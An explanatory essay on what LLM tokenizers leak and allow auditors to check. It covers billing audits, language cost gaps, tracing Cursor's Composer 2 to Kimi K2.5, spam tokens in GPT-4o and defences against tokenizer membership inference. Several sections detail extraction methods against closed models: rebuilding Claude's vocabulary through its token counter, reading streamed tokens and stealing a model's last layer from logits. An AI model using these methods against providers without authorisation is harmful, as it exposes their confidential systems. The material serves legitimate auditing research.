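Artola Velasco and colleagues leave open whether access to the tokenizer alone would be enough for an audit. An auditor with only the tokenizer could compare each reported count with the count from the standard split, and a large, persistent excess would be suspicious. A small excess would prove little, because the auditor wouldn't know how often the honest model departs from the standard split. Publishing the tokenizer therefore probably protects customers only from crude overcharging.

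### Reasoning that customers pay for but don't see

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 returned only a summary of this reasoning but charged for all of it. Providers have reason to hide the full text, since competitors could train their own models on it and attackers could use it to get around safety measures. But without the text, customers can't use a tokenizer to check the token count, and they couldn't check a per-character charge either.

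Researchers have proposed ways to audit token counts without relying on the customer's view. Hoque and colleagues tested three of them and found that a provider could overstate its counts and pass each one, in the worst case raising a $100 bill to about $1,569. The audits relied on evidence supplied by the provider. The paper concludes that an honest count must depend on something outside the provider's control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that reruns the request.

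None of those remedies requires the developer to publish its tokenizer. When most of the output is hidden reasoning, a public tokenizer lets the customer verify only the token counts of the prompt and the visible answer, which may be a small part of the bill.

### What each language costs

Customers who write in different languages can pay very different amounts for the same content, even when every token count is accurate. A tokenizer splits text into small pieces if the language was rare in its training text. For example, each letter of the Gujarati script takes three bytes, so a tokenizer that learned no Gujarati merges needs three tokens per letter.

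*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Even with tokenizers that work on single characters or bytes, the difference exceeded four times for some pairs of languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied OpenAI's service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more than English speakers and got worse results. A larger token count also means that less text fits into the model's context window.

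OpenAI reduced the gap a year later with a new tokenizer for GPT-4o. Its announcement, *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), gives token counts for one short text in twenty languages. The last two columns of this table show some of those counts divided by the English count for the same tokenizer.

| Language | Old tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Old cost relative to English | New cost relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
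| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures are probably still current, since OpenAI seems to have kept this vocabulary through GPT-6. But they come from a single text that OpenAI chose, and the list leaves out the small languages that had the largest gaps in 2023.

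Anyone can make the same measurement for a closed model that has a token counter. They submit each version of a document that exists in many languages, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and divide each token count by the English count. A long, varied document gives a more reliable ratio than one sentence.

For an auditor looking for neglected languages, this is better evidence than an estimate from the merge order, which is unreliable for languages with a small share of the data. A token counter doesn't show how much text in a language the developer used either, but it directly measures what that language's speakers pay. Part of a high ratio may come from the language itself, since some languages take more letters to express the same thing. The auditor can find out how much by comparing the ratio with other providers' ratios for the same document.

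Charging per character would change which speakers pay more, but costs would still differ between languages. A Chinese text has far fewer characters than its English translation, so Chinese speakers would pay much less if every character had the same price. The proof by Artola Velasco and colleagues allows a different price for each character, so a provider could set higher prices for Chinese characters. Customers could still check the bill by counting characters.

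### Tracing Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5

Buyers may also want to know whose model they are using. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a widely used AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on another company's model. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that showed the requests, and within hours found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is short for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

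Moonshot's own staff were also investigating, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits them with uncovering the link. The VibecodedThis blog post *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Yulun Du of Moonshot called the two models' tokenizers identical in a message Du later deleted. The tokenizer comparison is less well documented than the rest of the story because news outlets focused on the leaked name and Cursor's response.

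Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi, and another executive, Lee Robinson, said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after comparing possible base models on measures such as coding knowledge. Fortune (2026) lists Composer 2 among the products that American companies have made with Kimi.

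Without the leaked name and the confirmation, the tokenizer match would have been a good lead but not proof. Two developers who train their tokenizers separately will practically never get identical vocabularies, so a match means one copied the other's file or both took it from the same source. But a developer can use another's tokenizer and still train its own model, as Meta did when it built Llama 3's tokenizer on OpenAI's and the OLMo team did when it reused GPT-NeoX's.

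A tokenizer mismatch would have been more informative than a match. A company that builds on open weights will nearly always keep the tokenizer, because the weights depend on its token IDs. If Composer 2's tokenizer had differed from Kimi K2.5's, Kimi K2.5 would have been an unlikely base.

The strength of the conclusion an investigator can draw from a match depends on what else they know. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of models built on Kimi K2.5 keep its tokenizer and that 5% of other candidates use it for another reason. A match then multiplies the odds that a model was built on Kimi by 19. An investigator who already thought Kimi as likely as not would become 95% sure, while one who started at 10% would reach only 68%. In this case, the leaked name raised the starting odds a great deal.

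No leak revealed the base of Cursor's earlier model, Composer 1, so outsiders had to rely on indirect evidence. When Cursor released it in October 2025, Willison noticed that Cursor didn't say in its description whether it had trained the model from scratch, and that a Cursor researcher was evasive when people asked. VibecodedThis reports that Composer 1's tokenizer matched DeepSeek's. A DeepSeek model is therefore a plausible base, but Cursor could have borrowed only the tokenizer, and several DeepSeek models may share it.

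Outsiders can often run this comparison without the product's tokenizer files. They send varied texts to the product, note the number of input tokens billed, and count the tokens in the same texts with the public tokenizers of open-weight models. Subtracting the count for a short text from the count for a long one removes any fixed overhead. If the differences match those from one public tokenizer on dozens of texts in several languages and in code, the product very probably uses that tokenizer. Customers can't make this comparison if the vendor sells subscriptions and reports no token counts.

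There is political demand for such checks in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's committee on China, requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese models. It reported that American companies already use such models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download, adapt and rename a model. Buyers can compare tokenizers with little effort to decide which vendors to question.

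Comparing tokenizers can't detect every kind of borrowing. A developer can train a model on text that another model wrote, which doesn't require the same tokenizer. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. The House committee accuses major Chinese developers of training on outputs they harvested from American models.

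### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

An auditor can investigate data quality by reading the vocabulary. In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its tokenizer. *MIT Technology Review* reported that only three of them were phrases common in everyday conversation. The others were terms from gambling and pornography.

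Looking only at the longest tokens overstates the problem. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so a much longer token is usually a fixed phrase repeated many times in the training text, as advertising spam is. Spam still made up almost half of the broader group of tokens that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, compared with 1% for Qwen, so not every tokenizer trained on Chinese text has this problem.

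The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI filtered the Chinese part of its tokenizer's training text badly. It is weaker evidence about the model, since OpenAI could have removed the spam before training GPT-4o, and the vocabulary would look the same.

The release of gpt-oss in August 2025 gave outsiders a way to investigate this, because it has GPT-4o's vocabulary and public weights. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025), a post on the blog fi-le, compared the lengths of gpt-oss's token embedding vectors. Some of the Chinese spam tokens had unusually long vectors, unlike typical under-trained tokens. The post also reports that GPT-5 recognised some of these phrases, and concludes that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites.

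That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish where the phrases came from. News articles and blog posts about GPT-4o's spam tokens had quoted them for more than a year, so a model could have learned some of them from that coverage or from spam on ordinary websites. The evidence suggests that OpenAI didn't remove all such text, but it can't show how much was left.

This check is limited most when a developer offers only a token counter. An auditor can still test a phrase that is already under suspicion. If a six-character phrase adds only one token to a request, it has its own entry in the vocabulary. The phrases from GPT-4o's list would be a natural starting point for testing another company's closed model. But an auditor can't discover an unexpected phrase this way. Cai found the spam by looking through a list without knowing what would be on it.

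A clean vocabulary doesn't prove that the training data is clean, because a developer could filter only the sample it trains the tokenizer on, or delete embarrassing tokens before release.

### The same tokenizer, a different model

Token counts can't show which model answered a request. The seven OpenAI models that gave identical counts in William Liu's experiment included three versions of GPT-6, called Astra, Sol and Luna. If a reseller charged for Astra but secretly used Luna, the input counts on the bill would be the same. Researchers call this swap model substitution, and they test for it by comparing the models' answers instead of their token counts.

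Knowing a model's origin isn't enough to predict how it behaves. The Decoder notes that Composer 2's benchmark results differ from Kimi K2.5's because of Cursor's additional training. Some changes surprised Cursor: during reinforcement learning, the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using every tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviors. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi weights and went through its own further training.

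The House Homeland Security Committee worries about how Chinese models behave as well as where products' models come from, and warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A customer who has traced a product to Kimi K2.5 knows which published model to compare it with. But the customer still has to test the product itself to learn whether it writes safe code or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

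## How far the leaks can be closed

A developer who wants to reveal less can withhold the tokenizer's files, publish them without the merge order, alter the vocabulary before release, or train the tokenizer on text that contains nothing private. Outsiders have tested the first three measures, and each still leaked some information. All four also remove something auditors use.

### Rebuilding Claude's vocabulary from token counts

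Anthropic has not published a tokenizer for Claude 3 or any later model, but anyone with an account can send text to its free token counter. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* explains how a developer used the counter in February 2026 to identify 36,495 tokens in Claude Sonnet 4's vocabulary.

The counter returns one total, which includes the tokens Anthropic adds around each message. The message "a" counts as 8 tokens, so the developer first assumed that the overhead was always 7 and that any string with a count of 8 was a single token. But the overhead is 8 when a message starts with a digit, so the program had wrongly rejected 1,006 tokens, nearly all of them three-digit numbers. The counter also ignores line breaks at the end of a message, which had made 683 longer strings look like single tokens.

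The developer solved both problems by putting every candidate between two section signs (§), which don't merge with neighbouring characters. For example, if "§§" counts as 9 tokens and "§hello§" as 10, then "hello" is one token. In a check on 1,000 tokens, this method was right at least 99.8% of the time.

The developer also needed good guesses about which strings to test. About 93% of the confirmed tokens came from vocabularies that other companies had published, including some 29,000 from GPT-4's. BPE produces many of the same tokens whenever developers train it on similar web text. Other candidates came from word lists and from runs of repeated characters, such as 64 equals signs. Testing all 276,640 candidates takes 11 to 15 hours at the reported speed of five to seven checks a second.

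A program can use the confirmed tokens to estimate token counts offline by taking the longest matching token at each point in the text. The estimates were slightly high, with the true count about 96% of the estimate for Python code and 99% for English prose. Searching instead for the split with the fewest tokens improved the result by at most 0.4 percentage points, so most of the error came from tokens missing from the list.

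Those missing tokens are hard to find. *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0* describes a modified copy of the tool that tested roughly 485,000 strings and confirmed 38,360 tokens. By those figures, about 208,000 additional candidates produced fewer than 1,900 additional tokens, a success rate below 1%, compared with 13% for the original candidates.

Anthropic replaced the tokenizer in April 2026, as its announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* explains, so the February list doesn't describe newer models. The change gave only a few months of protection, because by November *ctok* could predict the counts of both tokenizers. It matched Anthropic's counter exactly on all 272 samples of program code that its developer had set aside for testing, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. It also matched the counter on nearly a million texts in 350 languages, but this is weaker evidence because its developer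 had used those texts to find the tokens.

### What the counter doesn't reveal

Token counts have not revealed the merge order. The February developer suggests that outsiders could reconstruct part of it if they knew where enough words split. To find these splits, the developer proposes cutting a string in two and comparing the sum of the two parts' token counts with the count for the whole string. If they are equal, the cut supposedly falls between two tokens.

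This test can give the wrong answer. Suppose "ab" and "bc" are both tokens and the tokenizer splits "abc" into "ab" and "c". Cutting after the "a" also gives two tokens, "a" and "bc", although the tokenizer doesn't split there. The documentation for *ctok* warns that its splits are only one possibility that fits the count.

Streamed replies also showed the splits directly. For *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* (2024), Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network. Anthropic's servers sent one token at a time, so each piece of the reply was a token. A provider can prevent this by sending several tokens together, though the text then appears slightly less smoothly.

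Without the merge order, nobody can use the precise method for estimating the mix of languages in the training text. An investigator could still count the known tokens in each language, but this is far less accurate even with a complete vocabulary. Counting would probably be even less accurate with a list compiled by searching other companies' vocabularies, because such a list has too few tokens in languages those companies neglected.

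Rare tokens, which reveal whether a developer used a particular dataset, also mostly stay hidden. A username from one forum is unlikely to be in another company's vocabulary, so the February method would not have included it as a candidate.

But someone who has the dataset knows which strings to try. Neither rebuilding project attempted the following procedure, so it is an inference. The investigator would train shadow tokenizers with and without the dataset and list the strings that become tokens only when it is included. They would then put each string between section signs and send it to the counter to see whether Claude's vocabulary contains it. The ideal test that Jain and colleagues derived needs only those yes-or-no answers, and checking 1,000 strings would take about three minutes.

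The result would be less reliable than with a published file. To train realistic shadow tokenizers, the investigator would have to guess the size of Claude's vocabulary and the rules that prepare text for splitting. Some of those rules are unusual. According to *ctok*'s documentation, Claude's tokenizer replaces capital letters and word boundaries with special markers before it splits the text into tokens.

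The new tokenizer may also have few rare tokens to find. The *ctok* list has 48,813 entries for the older Claude tokenizer and 15,283 for the one introduced with Opus 4.7. If the second list is nearly complete, the new vocabulary is less than a tenth the size of OpenAI's and has little room for forum usernames. Dataset tests get weaker as vocabularies shrink, so Anthropic may have reduced this leak by accepting higher token counts, though there is no sign that it did so for privacy.

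### Hiding the counts as well

A provider could withdraw its token counter, but customers who pay by the token would still need to know how many they used. In 2024 the researcher Sander Land identified about 22,000 Claude tokens, at first using only billing data.

Rounding the counts wouldn't help much either. An investigator could repeat a string 100 times, with section signs in between, and see whether the total rises by about 100 or about 200, a difference that rounding to the nearest ten doesn't hide. Limiting requests would slow a search through hundreds of thousands of strings but barely affect someone testing a few hundred. A provider could stop reporting counts altogether only if its prices didn't depend on tokens, for example if it charged per character.

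Providers had more success closing an earlier leak. A language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An outsider who collects more than 4,096 sets of scores can therefore work out the hidden state's size, which companies often keep secret.

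Two 2024 papers, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson and colleagues), showed that this attack works on commercial models. Both used the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returned on request. The first recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

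Providers could restrict the combination of features that the attack relied on without much disruption, because few customers needed it. Token counts are harder to withhold because every customer who pays by the token depends on them.

### A vocabulary that is already public

Withholding a tokenizer also fails when the new model uses an old one that is already public. The identical token counts Willison reported suggest that GPT-6 still uses the vocabulary OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI's silence about this protects very little, because anyone can download that vocabulary and compare its token counts with those on a GPT-6 bill.

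Confirming a guess in this way takes far fewer inputs than rebuilding a vocabulary. Confirmation took 31 texts for GPT-6, while rebuilding took more than a quarter of a million strings for Claude. A developer that has published a tokenizer therefore can't hide it again by declining to name it.

Matching token counts don't rule out small changes to the vocabulary. If OpenAI had deleted the Chinese spam tokens before it trained GPT-6, a test text without those phrases would still produce the same count. An auditor could check for this deletion by sending the spam phrases.

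### Publishing the vocabulary without the merge list

To let customers count tokens on their own machines, a developer could publish the vocabulary but withhold the merge order. The software would then need another way to split words. Sawada and Goyal tested two encoders that use only an unordered vocabulary.

Like the estimator of Claude's counts, the left-to-right encoder takes the longest matching token at each step, so it splits "quantize" into "quanti", "z" and "e".

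The maximal-compression encoder splits a word into the fewest possible tokens. It moves through the word and records the smallest number of tokens that can reach each position. In "quantize", the single token "quant" reaches the fifth letter, and the single token "quanti" reaches the sixth. Adding "ize" to "quant" finishes the word in two tokens, while "quanti" would need both "z" and "e", for a total of three. The encoder therefore chooses "quant" and "ize".

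Neither result is the split the model saw in training. Sawada and Goyal measured how much this matters by giving Qwen-2-7B the tasks from their tests of corrupted merge lists. ARC is a set of school science questions, scored, like MMLU, by the share of correct answers. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one.

| Task | Merge list | Left to right | Fewest tokens |
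|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.656 | 0.705 | 0.678 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Open-ended text | 0.904 | 0.985 | 0.927 |
| Czech to English, BLEU | 18.4 | 12.8 | 13.0 |

The improvements are surprising because the encoders split text in ways unfamiliar to the model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a gain of five percentage points is too large to come from a lucky choice of questions. But Sawada and Goyal have no firm explanation for it and tested only one model, so developers have little reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

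The loss in Czech translation is about 30%. Czech words have many endings, and a different split can separate an ending from its stem in a way that was rare in the model's training data. Another translation measure, COMET, fell from 0.685 to about 0.633 with both encoders, a drop Sawada and Goyal describe as modest. But a tokenizer with randomly shuffled merges got the same COMET score, even though its BLEU score was only 3.5. COMET evidently didn't separate usable translations from ruined ones in this test, so BLEU is the better guide here. German translation declined less, with COMET falling from 0.502 to 0.495 or below.

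The new encoders do much less damage than shuffling the merges because they change far fewer tokens. On the scientific prompts, the left-to-right encoder's output averaged about 30 token edits from the standard encoding, compared with 692 for shuffled merges. It still encoded every one of the 5,899 prompts differently from the standard encoding.

These losses come from switching encoders after training. A developer who used the left-to-right encoder from the start would train the model on text split the same way as customers' input, which should avoid the mismatch. Sawada and Goyal did not test this, and they warn that their results may not hold for languages with little training data or for scripts that don't run from left to right.

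Deleting the merge list doesn't hide it if the token IDs still follow the merge order, because anyone can reconstruct the list from them. The developer also has to renumber the tokens at random. In a finished model, this means reordering the rows of the embedding table to match the new IDs, which doesn't change the model's behavior. Renumbering can't protect a tokenizer that people have already downloaded.

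Renumbering may also not be enough for open-weight models. Tokens that are rare in training tend to have shorter embedding vectors, so someone with the weights might recover a rough order of frequency. That order would reflect the model's training text rather than the tokenizer's, and it would probably be too imprecise for the inequalities used in the best estimates of the data mix.

Membership inference mostly still works without the merge order. The Vocabulary Overlap test and Jain and colleagues' rare-token score depend only on which tokens are in the vocabulary. Frequency Estimation is the only effective test that uses the merge order. It does so to estimate how rare each token is, and an investigator could use counts from public text instead. Faulty tokens also stay in the vocabulary, as Sawada and Goyal acknowledge.

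### Removing rare tokens

A developer can weaken dataset tests only by changing which tokens the vocabulary contains. Tong and colleagues tried minimum-count filtering, which deletes tokens that occur fewer than a chosen number of times in the tokenizer's training text. Applying a minimum of 64 to a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens lowered the AUC of Vocabulary Overlap from 0.771 to 0.717, and the share of members caught at 1% false positives from 34.6% to 26.5%.

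If the developer used 5% of the sites on a regulator's list, the filter would lower the share of accusations that are correct from about 65% to 58%, which would matter little to an attacker who only wants leads.

With the filter, the tokenizer encoded 0.5% fewer bytes per token on Wikipedia text and 1.1% fewer on program code, so the same text needs roughly that many more tokens. Most developers could accept this, although Tong and colleagues present it as a loss of usefulness. The greater drawback is that the filter protects weakly, particularly for large sites. For sites with 800 to 1,199 pages, Vocabulary Overlap still had an AUC of 0.797 after filtering.

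Jain and colleagues' rare-token score produced a stranger result. The table shows its AUC without a filter and with three thresholds.

| Vocabulary size before filtering | No filter | Minimum 32 | Minimum 48 | Minimum 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.822 |
| 110,000 | 0.788 | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.788 |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.880 | 0.825 | 0.770 |
| 170,000 | 0.848 | 0.878 | 0.822 | 0.768 |
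| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 | 0.768 |

In nine of the fifteen filtered cases, the attack did better with the defence than without it. This is probably because Jain and colleagues chose new, better weights for the parts of their score when they attacked the filtered tokenizers, but kept a fixed set for the unfiltered ones. The filter itself is unlikely to be the cause. With a vocabulary of 80,000, the AUC rose by 0.07, although the filter can't have altered the tokenizer much, since Tong and colleagues found that it hardly changed compression.

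If so, the unfiltered scores understate what an attacker could achieve, and the table can't be used to measure how much protection the filter gives. Only comparisons among the filtered columns are reliable, and they show that a higher threshold helps with large vocabularies but makes no difference with the smallest.

The filter weakened the rare-token score when accusations have to be reliable. At a 1% false-positive rate, the score caught only 13% to 16% of members after filtering. An attacker who needs few false positives would use Vocabulary Overlap instead, which still caught 22% to 31%.

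### When the attacker knows about the defence

A defence can look effective because the attacker is still looking for evidence that the developer has removed. Jain and colleagues therefore tested each defence twice where they could, first against an unchanged attack and then against one adapted to the defence.

The clearest example is targeted removal, which deletes the tokens that best distinguish the datasets in the training text. Without a defence, the attack had an AUC of 0.822 in this experiment, somewhat lower than in the main tests. Removal reduced the AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but it rose to 0.653 when the attackers chose new weights for their measures of rarity.

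Another method, a compression test, raised the attack's score to 0.694. Deleting a token doesn't delete the word from the dataset, so the tokenizer now splits that word into smaller pieces. The test measures this splitting, which is greater in datasets that lost more of their tokens. Compression had been useless against ordinary tokenizers and worked here only because the defence had deleted tokens. About 60% of the attack's advantage over guessing survived, while the defence worsened the tokenizer's compression by 0.27%.

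The next table gives the results for vocabularies that started with 200,000 tokens.

| Defence | AUC, unchanged attack | AUC, adapted attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted removal | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.27% fewer bytes per token |
| Minimum count of 64 | 0.609 | 0.761 | 0.5% to 1.1% fewer bytes per token |
| Minimum count of 256 | Not reported | About 0.591 | About 115,000 tokens deleted |
| Randomised merges | Not reported | 0.710 to 0.712 | Not measured in the same test |
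| Cap on each site's contribution | Not reported | 0.725 | 1.2% fewer bytes per token with a vocabulary of 12,000 |

Only the minimum count of 256 brought the attack close to guessing, and it deleted more than half the vocabulary. Jain and colleagues don't report how much this reduced compression. Tong and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate, because their smallest tokenizer has about as many tokens as this filter leaves. It encoded 3% fewer bytes per token than their largest on Wikipedia text and 7% fewer on code. A company with a billion users would probably find a permanent 7% increase in tokens hard to justify.

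These AUC figures don't show how many members an adapted attacker would identify at a 1% false-positive rate, which matters more for an accusation against one company. An AUC of 0.694 could come from a few near-certain cases or from many weak hints.

### Random merges and limits on each site

Developers can also interfere with BPE while it runs. Tong and colleagues tried a version that picks pairs at random, with probabilities that favour the frequent ones:

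probability of joining a pair ∝ e^(λn)

Here n is the pair's current count, and λ sets how strongly the choice favours large counts. If two pairs occur 1,000 and 990 times, the first is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen when λ is 1, so the result is almost the same as ordinary BPE. When λ is 0.01, the first is only about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen, so the choice between them is nearly random.

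The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's or one source's data can barely change the published result. Tong and colleagues don't claim that guarantee, because one website can contain the same pair many times. They found the attack got much weaker only when the noise was strong enough to damage compression badly.

Jain and colleagues saw almost no effect at any noise level they tried. The two results are compatible because Tong and colleagues attacked with Frequency Estimation, which relies on the merge order that random merges scramble, while the rare-token score does not use that order. Mild noise changes the order in which tokens enter the vocabulary but mostly doesn't change which tokens get in. Stronger noise lets in less useful tokens, which makes compression worse.

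Neither group tested whether random merges would hide the mix of languages. Mild noise probably wouldn't hide it, because the method for estimating the mix already works when some merges contradict one another, and each language affects thousands of merges.

Capping how much any one site can add to the counts addresses the problem more directly. If each site can add only one to the count of a pair, a forum that repeats a username 900 times has no more influence than a page that mentions it once. Jain and colleagues' attack fell to an AUC of 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, but was back at 0.725 with 200,000.

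The amount of training text may explain the difference. The training half had about 2,070 sites, so under a cap of one, no pair's count could exceed that number. To fill 200,000 places, BPE would have to include strings that only a handful of sites use, and one site's text could still determine whether such a string gets in. The cap might work better for a commercial developer with text from millions of sites, because the counts would be much larger. This is a guess, because the experiment used only one collection.

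Jain and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested their attack against a tokenizer whose developer added carefully measured noise to the counts during training. That approach could guarantee differential privacy. They conclude only that the four defences they tested are inadequate for large vocabularies, not that an effective defence is impossible.

Filtering may be worthwhile even if it doesn't defeat a statistical attack. A developer can delete personal names and internal project names by hand. Filtering rare tokens before training the model should also remove some leftover fragments that would otherwise become faulty tokens.

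### Training the tokenizer on public text

All the leaks described so far exist because the developer trained the tokenizer on text it wanted to keep private. A developer could avoid them by training the tokenizer on a public collection and using the private text only for the model. Even skilled analysis of the published files would then reveal information only about the public collection.

The evidence for this measure is indirect, because the known cases are tokenizers that one developer borrowed from another. Tong and colleagues point out that the Chinese model ChatGLM uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so a membership test on it could reveal only what data OpenAI used. They list this as a limitation of their attack, which means that borrowing the tokenizer works as a defence for ChatGLM's developer. But the tokenizer still carries traces of OpenAI's private text, so borrowing doesn't protect the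 developer that made it.

Compression might suffer if the public text differs too much from what customers write. The target tokenizers in Tong and colleagues' experiments suggest that the loss can be small. They were trained only on public English web pages, but they compressed code, mathematics and a multilingual test set about as well as commercial tokenizers. A developer with customers in many languages would still need public text in each of those languages, or speakers of the missing languages would pay for far more tokens.

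Faulty tokens are a more definite drawback. They are more likely when the tokenizer and the model are trained on separate text collections, as the OLMo team found with its borrowed tokenizer. Before training the model, a developer can reduce the number of faulty tokens by removing those that hardly occur in the private text. But this step uses the private text, so the missing tokens could reveal a little about it.

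Competitors can still learn from a developer's choice of public text. If 40% of the mix is non-English, they can see that the developer cares about other languages. The model's output also remains a source of evidence about its training data.

Training the tokenizer on public text would allow a check that isn't possible today. BPE normally gives the same result every time, so if the developer named the collection, its exact version and the settings, anyone could repeat the training and compare the merge lists. A perfect match would show that the tokenizer contains no trace of private data. Even with the tokenizer fully explained, auditors could learn almost nothing about the model from it.

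Developers can do this only when they build a new model, because a finished one depends on its existing token IDs.

| Measure | Leak closed | Leak left | Audit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold all files | Merge order, and with it precise estimates of the mix | Most common tokens, through token counts; probably rare strings that someone already suspects | Independent recounts of a bill, open-ended searches for spam, estimates of the mix |
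| Publish an unordered vocabulary and encode without merges | Precise estimates of the mix | Dataset tests, rough estimates of the mix, faulty tokens | Precise estimates of the mix |
| Remove rare tokens | Names and codes that anyone could read; part of the evidence about datasets | Dataset tests by adapted attackers; estimates of the mix | Some of a copyright owner's evidence and some signs of poor data |
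| Randomise the merges | Little, unless compression suffers badly | Dataset tests; probably estimates of the mix | Repeating the training to verify the file, unless the developer also publishes the random choices |
| Cap each site's contribution | Most evidence about single sites in small vocabularies | Much of that evidence in large vocabularies | Some evidence about single sites; accurate estimates of the mix |
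| Train on separate public text | Traces of private text in the tokenizer | Evidence in the model's output and weights | Nearly all inferences from the tokenizer to the model's training data |

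## Disclosure duties and trade secrets

A developer who keeps its tokenizer secret may still have to publish a summary of its training data, as both the European Union and California require. Neither requires developers to publish tokenizer files or the share of each language and source, so a merge list can still provide figures that the summary may omit.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include all the large language models behind chatbots. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires developers to prepare three documents.

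| Document | Who can see it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office (the EU's regulator for these models) and national authorities, on request | How the developer trained and tested the model |
| Information for other companies | Companies that build products on the model | What the model can and can't do, and the type and origin of its training data |
| Public summary | Everyone | The content used for training |

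None of these disclosures has to include the tokenizer. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists what companies building on a model must receive, includes the format and maximum size of inputs but doesn't mention how the model splits them into tokens.

The Act comes closest to addressing tokenizers in its exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence. Developers of these models don't have to prepare the first two documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information on how to use it. Article 53 doesn't say whether that includes the tokenizer, but nobody can use the parameters properly without it.

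Developers can comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), which provides a form for the first two documents. The form has no field for tokenizer files and mentions "tokenizing" only as an example of data processing. In another field, the developer describes the data's languages and subjects in about 200 words. This description goes to the authorities but not to companies that build on the model.

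The AI Office can request additional information it needs for its work. That could include a merge list or the exact data mix, but the Office would have to keep any trade secrets confidential.

### How much the public summary reveals

Developers write the public summary using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). To protect trade secrets, the Commission doesn't require them to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources".

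The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle range is 10,000 times the smallest. Which box applies can also depend on the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits a collection into 9 trillion tokens and another produces 30% more, the second count is 11.7 trillion, which is in the top range. Developers may explain how they counted, but only in an optional comment.

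The next table compares the summary with what outsiders can learn from a published tokenizer.

| Question | Public summary | Published tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Which text does it describe? | The model's, at every stage of training | The tokenizer's |
| How much text was there? | One of three ranges | No information |
| How much was in each language? | A description of the languages, without shares | Estimated percentages, unreliable for small languages |
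| How much was code or books? | Types of content, without shares | Estimated percentages |
| Did the developer use a certain website? | A list of the largest sites the developer collected itself | A statistical test that misses most members |
| Did the developer license any text? | Yes or no | No information |

The list of websites is the most useful part of the summary for copyright owners. It must name the top 10% of the internet domains that the developer collected, ranked by amount of content. If a developer had collected only the 4,133 sites in Tong and colleagues' experiments, the list would name 413 of them, probably including most of the large sites that their tests detect best. Copyright owners wouldn't need the tests for those sites.

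But the list covers only pages that the developer collected itself or had others collect for it. For a public collection such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, the developer names the collection and, if it used only part, describes in general terms how it chose that part. A site's owner can look up whether the archive contains the site but can't tell whether the developer's filters kept it. A test on the vocabulary could provide some evidence of whether they did. The Commission also recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used those sites.

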